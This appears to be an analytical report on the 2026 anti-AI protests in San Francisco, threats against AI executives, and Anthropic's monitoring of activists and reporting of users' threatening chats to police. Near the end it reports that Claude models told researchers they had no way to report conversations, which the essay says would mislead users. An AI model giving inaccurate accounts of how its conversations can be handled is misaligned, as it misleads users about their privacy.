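Warnings of extinction could explain only two of the five cases, but one of those is the only serious attempt to harm an AI executive. They do not explain the hostility that local officials face. By April, the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against officials over AI policy or data centers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blames the movement for a "new wave of political violence". It opens with two attacks, but OpenAI said that one of them, the April 12 gunfire, had nothing to do with Altman.

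Executives' predictions are hard to test as a cause of the violence because they overlap heavily with the campaigners' warnings. A person who fears extinction could have learned the fear from Altman, from Yudkowsky or from a film. If predictions of mass unemployment led to attacks, some attackers should complain about lost jobs, but none of the five did. The closest case is the threat to the chief executive of WiseTech Global, who had announced job cuts because of AI, but that grievance was about actual layoffs rather than a forecast.

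Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines: The Rise of Anti-Technology Extremism*, offers a way to connect these different complaints. He told Goldman that anti-technology extremists see technology as a single system whose parts depend on one another. AI is now used in warfare, in monitoring workers and in surveilling demonstrators, so for many people it represents "the sum of all fears". On this view, a data center and a chief executive could be targets for the same reason. The published evidence on Moreno-Gama does not fit this view very well. He allegedly listed people who run and fund AI companies, which suggests that he objected to AI in particular rather than to technology as a whole.

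Lubrano also warns against confusing groups that want to destroy technology by force with those that want a pause or regulation. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the campaign groups, and advises governments and companies to engage with them. He argues that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Weiss-Blatt, by contrast, expects the campaigners' message itself to produce more violence. The two recommend nearly opposite things, and if Lubrano is right, ignoring or discrediting the groups would be a mistake.

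Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. FBI agents spent several hours collecting material at Moreno-Gama's home in Texas, and his devices may show what he read and when. If he mostly followed campaigners, and his plans took shape as their language grew harsher, Weiss-Blatt's argument would be much stronger. If he mostly quoted AI executives, the blame would shift towards them. A full psychiatric report could help show whether he formed the plan before or after he became ill. Similar evidence would be needed about other attackers, because one case cannot show what causes the violence in general.

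The companies' change of tone offers another rough test. If executives' predictions were a major cause, threats that mention jobs or extinction should fall as those predictions become rarer, while threats over refunds and data centers should not. Nobody has published counts of threats by grievance, though Anthropic and OpenAI could probably compile them from their security records.

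## The Bay Area protests and their relation to the violence

On July 11, 2026, three months after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to ask for a pause in the race to build more powerful AI. Five days after the march, Google employees rallied over layoffs in Mountain View, south of the city. The march and the rally had different organizers and demands, and both grew out of campaigns that began before the April attack. The Journal published its article about executives' fears between the two protests, so a reader could easily mistake all three for parts of one story.

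### The march of July 11

The campaign group Stop the AI Race organized the march with a coalition of other groups. Four days beforehand, Michael Trazzi, one of its organizers, wrote that he expected about 200 people from 13 groups, in a series of forum posts titled *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*. Turnout seems to have been at least that high. Hunter, who photographed the march for the news site Mission Local, reported "hundreds" in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026). The novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026).

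The marchers walked from OpenAI across the Fourth Street bridge and past the baseball stadium, during a Giants game, to Anthropic's headquarters, and finished at Google DeepMind's office. They carried banners with slogans such as "AI is not inevitable" and "Pause AI". Sloan described the mood as "goofy and polite" and was delighted to find a marching band. People promoting the march had said that police would escort it the whole way, and no arrests have been reported.

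Trazzi planned to bring back several speakers from a march held in March. They were Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of superintelligence; David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal; and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. He also wanted speakers from other groups in the coalition. In the same post, he passed on a prediction by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants would come from "our conspiracy", a joking name for people who worry about AI catastrophe, and half from groups that oppose data centers and similar things.

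Nobody seems to have counted how many of the marchers worked in technology. There is better evidence of support for a slowdown within AI companies. At the end of July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these employees had asked Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. That is several times the number who marched, though signing a petition takes less effort than protesting outside one's employer's office on a Saturday.

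### The conditional pause

Stop the AI Race's one demand of the companies is that the chief executive of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other major laboratory credibly does the same.

The argument for a conditional promise to pause begins with the executives' own warnings. After the March protest, Futurism quoted Trazzi as saying that "it's the lab CEOs themselves that [say] the risk is real". If they believe this, they have a reason to stop, but each can answer that stopping alone would only let rivals take the lead. The conditional promise is meant to address that objection, because a company that makes it gives up nothing unless its rivals stop too. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), Trazzi says that once all the companies have agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing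 of AI".

The organizers think some executives are close to agreeing. In May, Stop the AI Race wrote on its event page that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and that Dario Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if the race were only between himself and Hassabis. Sloan points to a more recent post by the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, which said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Trazzi replies that expecting to do something is different from committing to it. The group has a reason to want firmer wording, since it says that in February Anthropic quietly dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its own AI became too dangerous.

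The demand is unusually modest for a protest movement, which is why Sloan joined. He wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He thinks that a powerful technology operating "in a way that no one really understands" calls for caution whether or not it threatens human extinction, and that a pause would show that people can still choose how to develop it.

The demand is modest enough that a chief executive could meet it without changing anything. In Trazzi's version, the promise takes effect only if every other major company and China also stop, which the executive might think will never happen. The word "credibly" creates most of the difficulty, because somebody would have to check that laboratories in several countries had stopped. Public promises would still be useful, because companies could no longer say that their rivals would refuse, and governments would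 have a starting point for working out how to check.

The July march was the group's second in San Francisco in 2026. The first, on March 21, made the same demand. Campbell reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic in March, while *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by one of the marchers, suggests there were about 150. Trazzi also called the March protest the largest of its kind in the country. If he was right, a few hundred people in July was a real increase, but from a very small base.

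### The Google workers' rally

On July 16 members of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some workers at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, delivered a petition to Google's campus in Mountain View. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) described "dozens" of workers at the protest. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) put the number at more than 100, and reported that the petition was addressed to chief executive Sundar Pichai and three other executives. Pichai did not meet the union's leaders, but they told KQED that their conversation with one of his staff was productive.

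The workers asked for four things:

- guaranteed severance pay;
- voluntary exit packages as a settled policy, so that people who want to leave can go before the company forces others out;
- the option of taking severance as extended paid leave, which would preserve workers' health coverage and immigration status;
- an end to a performance review system that, according to one of the speakers, grades employees on a curve.

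Parul Koul, a software engineer and the union's president, said the campaign began in January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people "overnight". She said management had blamed economic headwinds for each round of cuts since then, while the company's value rose from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion. She described the layoffs as "profit being put over the people that make this company run". Other speakers talked about colleagues who had lost their visa sponsorship along with their jobs.

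Google had over 190,000 employees in March, so about 2.4 percent of them signed the petition. Actual support may be higher, because signing a petition to management is risky for anyone already worried about being laid off.

Google could grant all four of the union's demands and keep releasing stronger models at the same pace, and a pause would not give anyone a right to severance. The two causes are connected through spending on AI. KQED reports that several technology companies have cut staff while citing the cost of AI, including data centers. If a pause reduced that spending, it might remove one reason for layoffs, though it could also lead to job losses at the companies that had to pause. Based on the reported demands, someone could easily have supported the Google petition and thought the march absurd.

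### Earlier campaigns inside technology companies

The Google petition followed a spring of similar disputes, which *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) treats as a single wave of organizing. The dispute most closely connected to AI was at Meta. On May 12, employees posted flyers in at least five of its American offices against a program that records staff computer use, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. More than 1,600 workers signed a petition against it. In June, Meta said employees could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, a small concession but more than many workplace petitions achieve.

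Laid-off employees of Oracle, a software company, had less success. In April more than 600 of them signed a letter asking for higher severance and longer healthcare coverage. They said Oracle had used them to train AI systems before firing them. The company told them it would accept only individual letters, but when they sent those too, nothing happened.

Workers at Google DeepMind in Britain voted in May to unionize, partly to stop the company from providing AI for military use. Their campaign has more in common with the San Francisco march than the Mountain View rally does, because it concerns the technology's effects on people outside the company. But it would not stop DeepMind from building stronger systems for other purposes.

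Emily Mazo, who researches technology workers' organizing at Columbia University, told Bansal that layoffs since late 2022 and the promise of automated programming have made these workers feel much less secure than they did five or ten years ago. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, said that once Google and its workers had settled how the company would handle their jobs, "then we can start making more powerful demands". He did not say what those would be. They might include limits on AI, which could bring the workplace campaigns closer to the street protests, though the two were still separate in July.

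### The protests from September to November

By September the marchers also wanted local government to act. Amodei had just endorsed slowing the AI race (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Trazzi wrote that Amodei and Altman had both called for governments to help set the pace, and that the federal government had not yet responded. Stop the AI Race therefore called a march for September 17 from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, to demand that the mayor and the Board of Supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within San Francisco.

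This demand was less well designed than the one in July, because a city probably could not stop companies from developing models, and a company facing such an order could move the work elsewhere. Turnout was also much lower. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. The organizers had given only a few days' notice of a march on a Thursday morning, which probably explains most of the drop.

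About two dozen people also rallied at OpenAI on October 20, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, organized the rally as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development until Congress and the public could set rules. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke, but the crowd again had several causes, and some of the signs were about water and data centers.

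Activists used Indybay, a website where anyone can publish, to announce another march for November 14. No news coverage confirms that it took place or how large it was.

The protest of November 19 is much better documented. Anthropic's shares began trading that day in the largest public offering on record, and more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reported seeing police handcuff at least four of them by 2:30 p.m. for blocking the front doors. A police lieutenant said officers would ticket the four, give them a court date and release them. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) also reported about four arrests.

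The protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was among them. The protesters drew on Anthropic's S-1, in which the company warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They thought it was wrong for a company to sell shares in something it described that way. Anthropic could fairly answer that securities law requires the warning, but this would not address their objection to the product.

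On the same day, police in New York arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the front door of Nasdaq's building in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a group called Stop Funding Billionaires organized that protest. The group argued mainly that index funds would expose working people's retirement savings to a crash in AI shares. Some participants also objected to the military's use of Claude.

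| Date (2026) | Place | Main demand | Reported size | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Conditional pause | Dozens, or about 150 by a marcher's account | None known |
| July 11 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Conditional pause | Hundreds | None known |
| July 16 | Google's campus in Mountain View | Protection against layoffs | Dozens, or more than 100 | None known |
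| September 17 | Outside the Dreamforce conference | A pause enforced by the city | About two dozen | None known |
| October 20 | OpenAI | A freeze and federal regulation | About two dozen | None known |
| November 19 | Anthropic | A ban on recursive self-improvement | More than 100 | About four |

### Civil disobedience

The November arrests in San Francisco followed a method already used by Stop AI, a separate group from Stop the AI Race, whose members had repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. They do this openly and expect the police to come. One of the four people arrested at Anthropic was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had earlier held the 30-day hunger strike there. Stop AI has said it removed him in 2025, but Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* later described him as affiliated with the group, and he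 protested alongside it again in November.

KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that police had arrested Reichstadter at OpenAI for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away. The month before, a member of the activists' defense team had served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Serving a subpoena is lawful and this one harmed nobody, but to a bodyguard it would have looked for a moment like a stranger rushing at Altman.

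Companies therefore have some reason to include protests in their security planning, even if every protester is peaceful. A blocked door can keep staff from leaving in an emergency, and a guard has only seconds to decide what someone running at the entrance intends. These risks are a good reason to have trained guards at the door on the day of a protest, but they have little bearing on whether an executive needs protection at home.

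### Looking for a link with the threats

The July march came too early to be a response to the Journal's article, and it was not clearly a response to the April attack either. Before the attack, Stop the AI Race had advertised its March protest as a "peaceful, nonviolent march", and in May it used nearly the same words for the next one. The promise of nonviolence therefore does not suggest that the firebombing changed the organizers' plans.

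In May the group planned to march on June 27 from Anthropic to OpenAI and then xAI, finishing in Dolores Park. The march took place two weeks later, started at OpenAI and went to Google DeepMind instead of xAI. The organizers had warned that the route might depend on turnout, and they gave no sign that security played a part. They had addressed their demand to Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and the new route suited it better because it stopped at an office of each man's company.

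There is also little evidence that companies tightened their security for the protests. In November, police officers formed a line across Anthropic's entrance, but they were responding to protesters who had blocked it. No company has announced extra guards for the July march. OpenAI and Anthropic probably made some preparations for a crowd of hundreds three months after the attack, but companies seldom publish such arrangements.

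No public report connects anyone at the July march or the Google rally with a threat against an executive. PauseAI, which had a large banner at the march, says that Moreno-Gama never attended its events. The March protest took place 20 days before the attack on Altman's home, and Moreno-Gama may have read about it, but his earlier messages to campaign groups suggest that he was already thinking about violence. Neither the job applicant nor the customer who allegedly made threats against Anthropic is known to have joined a protest.

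The closest connection between the protests and the violence is a Stop AI co-founder, other than Reichstadter, whom callers accused of threatening OpenAI in November 2025. If the callers were right, someone who helped start a protest group became a danger to the people it was protesting against. This gives companies good reason to take notice when a committed activist falls out with his own side. It is much weaker evidence about people who attend marches, and nobody has publicly linked the co-founder to the April attack.

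None of the San Francisco incidents recorded between April and August happened in July, the month of the largest march, so their timing does not support the idea that protests set off threats. But there were so few incidents that a month without one means little, and May had none either. If threats and protests turn out to have risen together over the year, the most likely explanation would be that the same news about AI angered or frightened both the protesters and the people making threats.

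There is no documented causal link between the protests and the violence in either direction, but they overlap in other ways. The July march began at the headquarters where a man had struck the doors with a chair in April, and it stopped at the company where another man had entered the lobby with his warning. The writings attributed to Moreno-Gama express a fear of extinction that also motivated many of the marchers. The Google rally has almost no such overlap, since none of the recorded San Francisco threats targeted Google or concerned layoffs.

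The marchers' methods were very different from the attacker's. Stop the AI Race published the time and route of its protests and invited strangers to sign up, which gave the companies and the police days to prepare. Whoever threw the firebomb came at night and ran. Violence would also undermine the marchers' demand. A conditional pause needs chief executives who are willing to make a public promise and have the authority to keep it, and an attack on one of them would make the others less likely to appear in public with the people asking for a pause.

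## Objections to companies monitoring protesters

In September, *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) argued that Anthropic was doing much more than preparing for announced protests. The article, first published in The American Prospect, describes an extensive system for watching activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. It calls this approach "pre-crime", meaning that the company tries to predict incidents and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime has occurred. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment and does not appear to have responded publicly since.

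### What the article found and what it inferred

The evidence comes mainly from a job posting and a podcast. In August, Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist, at $180,000 to $230,000 a year, to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The threats listed included terrorism, crime, hostile governments and "activism". Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, a June posting for a more senior job, has nearly the same list, so the choice of word was deliberate.

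In the podcast, recorded in 2025, a manager of Anthropic's security operations center recalled an executive's trip to a large city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, a firm that alerts corporate clients to breaking events, gave Anthropic about an hour's notice that the organizers had moved the protest forward. Security staff then changed the executive's route. According to Boguslaw, an Anthropic security manager also said on the podcast that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management".

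Anthropic's analysts follow activism, and the company uses news of protests to keep its executives away from crowds, but there is little evidence that it does more. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that nothing in the podcast suggests Anthropic investigated the people at that protest or can predict who will commit a crime. "Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's word, borrowed from science fiction. When security staff talk about prediction, they may only mean working out where a crowd will be at a given time.

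Other outlets also made the claim stronger when they repeated it. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* said the advertised job would involve a "pre-crime" approach, whereas Boguslaw had used the term for the company's security work in general.

His suspicion still has some basis. The June posting mentions a separate Protective Intelligence team that assesses "individuals and groups who may pose a risk to our people", which could include a campaign group. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, an earlier posting, describes a job that involves searching social media and the dark web, investigating "persons of interest" and building relationships with police and intelligence agencies. A team with those duties could closely watch lawful activists. Anthropic has not said what an activist would have to do to become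 a person of interest.

Boguslaw also accuses the company of hypocrisy, because it refused in early 2026 to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Its usage policy forbids customers to use its products for predictive policing or for tracking people's location without consent. As Tech Times UK notes, the alert about the protest came from Samdesk, and there is no evidence that the security team used Claude, so the company does not seem to have broken its rules. Learning that a protest has started early is also very different from surveillance of a whole population. But a company that thinks predictive policing is too risky for its customers should be able to explain how its own security staff avoid the same mistakes.

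Other companies have done similar monitoring. CNBC reported in 2019 that Facebook, now Meta, kept a list of people its guards should look out for, including users who had threatened the company, and could use location data from its apps to find some of them. Facebook denied overstepping. Less is publicly known about similar work at OpenAI and Google, but that may just be because Anthropic has described its security jobs more openly.

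### Assessing a person and watching a movement

Specialists in threat assessment start with a person whose behavior has worried someone, then look for the signs of preparation described earlier, such as a specific target or a weapon. In its earlier posting, Anthropic asks for experience with WAVR-21, a guide that lists 21 factors for judging the risk of workplace violence. In this work, a person's opinion of AI matters only if it seems to be leading them towards an attack.

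A team that monitors a movement starts with a subject, such as opposition to AI, and collects what supporters say and plan. It could end up with a file on anyone who protests, whereas an assessment team may open a few dozen files a year.

Investigating only people who have made threats would miss many of the most dangerous people. In the 1990s the US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. Security staff therefore have good reason to look for signs that someone is preparing an attack, as well as for threats. That does not justify recording who attends rallies, because almost nobody who attends one goes on to attack anyone.

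A company can also monitor a protest without tracking individual protesters. It can decide whether to change a car's route or put more guards on a door from the time, place and likely size of the crowd, and the names of the people attending add very little. The Samdesk alert, the most detailed example in Boguslaw's article, seems to have been this kind of monitoring, so it is one of the least troubling examples there.

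### The case against monitoring and the case for it

Critics object to putting "activism" on the same list as terrorism because analysts told to look for threats among activists will probably find some. A company's misjudgment can then lead to police involvement. Police in Philadelphia were already tracking lawful criticism of AI, according to records The Intercept made public, so they might be receptive to a company's suspicions.

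Boguslaw expects this to get worse if the federal government designates AI as critical infrastructure, like water and electricity. He thinks AI companies would then receive more intelligence from federal agencies and have more say over whom those agencies consider dangerous. Ordinary opponents of data centers could be labeled extremists. He attributes the proposal to "AI's boosters", naming Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group mostly campaigns for AI safeguards, so the description is odd, but his worry does not depend on the group's motives.

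People may also keep quiet if they think a company is watching them. A resident might stay away from a hearing on a data center, and an engineer who hopes to work at Anthropic might not join a march. There is some evidence that surveillance has this effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal. Nobody has measured a similar effect among critics of AI. People still protested at Anthropic in November after Boguslaw's article, but there is no way to count those who stayed home because of it.

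The companies' best argument is that they have a duty to protect their staff. Since July 2024, California has required most employers to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence and to log violent incidents, including threats. An employer that ignored public posts about attacking its office would find that hard to defend if an attack followed. Reading public posts is legal, and journalists and researchers do it routinely.

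Attackers also often reveal their plans. Most of the lone actors in *Bombing Alone* told family or friends, which is a better reason to listen to the people around a potential attacker than to scan strangers' posts. Stop AI says Daniel Moreno-Gama asked about violence on its forum, so activists there had a chance to notice him that no company had. If activists believe Anthropic keeps files on them, they will be less willing to call its security team about someone who worries them. A company that monitors activists broadly could therefore lose some of its best warnings.

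### Reporting a chat to the police

In August, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police who had written that he had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Nobody has linked the man to a campaign, so the case doesn't show how the company treats activists, but it is relevant to the complaint that companies report people before any crime. He wrote the messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). A spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard, "This is our safeguards process working as intended."

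Two similar reports have since become public:

| Case (2026) | Alleged target | What Anthropic passed on | Time from first message to police action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, San Francisco | Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff | A description of the chat, without the messages | Anthropic called police after more than three days | No arrest or charge by September 4 |
| September, Florida | A sheriff's office | The user's statements | Arrest within about four days | Felony charge |
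| November, South Korea | Anthropic's headquarters | The messages and user information | Visit to the user's home after eight days | Police closed the matter at the scene |

*You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the woman in the Florida case allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, and human reviewers passed them to law enforcement. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a diary. Her arraignment was due on November 2. Anthropic's staff were not the target, so the company is evidently not using these reports only to protect its executives.

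The Korean user, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that Anthropic passed his messages and details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. Officers traced him through his IP address and went to his home with a special unit on standby. They found no explosives, and he said he had been swearing as a joke. *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (环球时报, 2026) adds that the police had not opened a formal case.

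Critics would say that Anthropic sent armed officers after a man who was merely rude to a chatbot, and that the San Francisco user had only typed. A defender would answer that the company could not know either man was joking, and that it is the job of the police to check. A threat can also itself be a crime, so "before a crime" is not always accurate.

The defender could also point to a case in which a company did not alert the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account because of activity linked to violence. Eight months later, the person linked to the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI said it had not told the police because nothing pointed to an imminent attack, according to a news report republished by LexisNexis (2026). The family of an injured girl sued the company. Under a policy OpenAI published in August 2025, human reviewers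 could refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. A plan for an attack months away may not meet that standard.

OpenAI's policy drew criticism when it became known. Futurism quoted one user complaining that the response to a harmful product was to "call the police" instead of fixing it. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, had less sympathy for people who had demanded stronger guardrails and then disliked the result.

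Even an accurate system will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag about 10,090 people, fewer than 1 percent of them dangerous. If human reviewers then cleared 99 percent of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, the police would still receive the names of about 100 harmless people and 90 dangerous ones. Real reviewers would do worse, since they cannot tell from a message alone whether its writer is joking or planning an attack.

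The threat of lawsuits pushes companies to lower their threshold for disclosure. Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face significant liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But as AI companies become more hated, he said, "there's more pressure on them to over-disclose", even about people the police should leave alone.

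Boguslaw's sharpest criticism of the August report is that Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing internal policy. The refusal kept the rest of the man's conversation private, but officers had to rely on the company's reading of a possible joke about its own chief executive. Sending only the threatening messages, with enough context to judge the tone, would have been fairer to everyone. Anthropic did pass on messages in the Korean case, but it is unclear whether its policy had changed by then or it treats the FBI differently.

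### What the law permits

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not stop a private company from watching a lawful protest. California's main privacy law gives residents the right to see the personal information a large business holds about them, but it excludes posts they have made public. The state attorney general concluded in 2022 that the law covers a business's inferences about a person, even those drawn from public information. An activist could therefore ask Anthropic what conclusions it has recorded about them, although an exception might let the company withhold some of the answer. The law also allows businesses to cooperate with the police over conduct they reasonably believe may be illegal.

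Federal labor law gives employees a protection against monitoring by their own employer that other protesters, such as neighbors of a data center, do not have. Spying on workers who organize over pay or conditions can be an unfair labor practice, so Google would take a legal risk if it monitored a union rally the way it might monitor a march by outsiders.

The law treats private messages differently from public posts. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that carry or store communications from voluntarily giving their contents to the government. A company may disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay". Courts have not clearly settled how the act applies to chatbots. If it does apply, Anthropic would have to explain why an emergency could wait from Friday to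 Tuesday, though it may not have read the messages until Tuesday. Withholding the transcript would not have avoided the issue, because the act defines "contents" to include the substance of a message.

Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than the federal exception, which does not mention property. The version in force since September 10, after the August report, allows disclosure that the company believes in good faith is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Anthropic might argue that users consented by accepting its terms, but few people who vent to a chatbot have read those terms.

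Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but there appears to be no general duty to report threats of violence. If a company volunteers someone's messages to California's own police, state law generally requires the police to destroy them within 90 days unless the sender or recipient consents or a court lets the police keep them.

Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that another person may see. The defense in the Florida prosecution could argue that nobody else was meant to read an entry in a digital diary. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's staff can read chats. On that argument, the company's monitoring would help turn a private remark into a crime.

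### Possible safeguards

Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides to call the police, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to flagged conversations below that threshold. He does not think the company should have stayed silent in August or in the Florida case. Users cannot learn these rules by asking Claude either. He cites a November paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno, who put the same questions to chatbots from Anthropic, Baidu and Meta. Two versions of Claude replied that the model has no way to report a conversation. One added that police involvement would typically require a subpoena or similar legal process. That may be true of most cases, but it would have misled all three users in the table.

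Publishing the threshold would do Anthropic little harm. A few people might learn to word their threats more carefully, but most of those who make threats in anger would not. The company could also publish how many users it reports and how many of those reports lead to a charge. Anthropic already releases half-yearly figures on government requests for data, but those need not include reports it makes on its own initiative.

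A federal rule on shared police intelligence databases offers a model for monitoring outside the chatbot. Police may not record a person's political views or associations in those databases unless the information directly relates to crime and they have reasonable suspicion that the person is involved. They must also review each entry within five years and delete it if they can no longer justify it. The rule does not bind companies, but Anthropic could adopt a similar one for its files on persons of interest and have someone outside the security team check them. It could still prepare for marches and investigate threats.

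In serious cases, a California employer can also ask a judge for a workplace violence restraining order. The employer must present evidence of a credible threat or other unlawful conduct, the accused person can respond, and the judge may not prohibit constitutionally protected speech. This is slower than calling the police and doesn't help in an emergency. But when someone's messages have worried a company for months, it gives that person a hearing, unlike being put on a private list of suspects.
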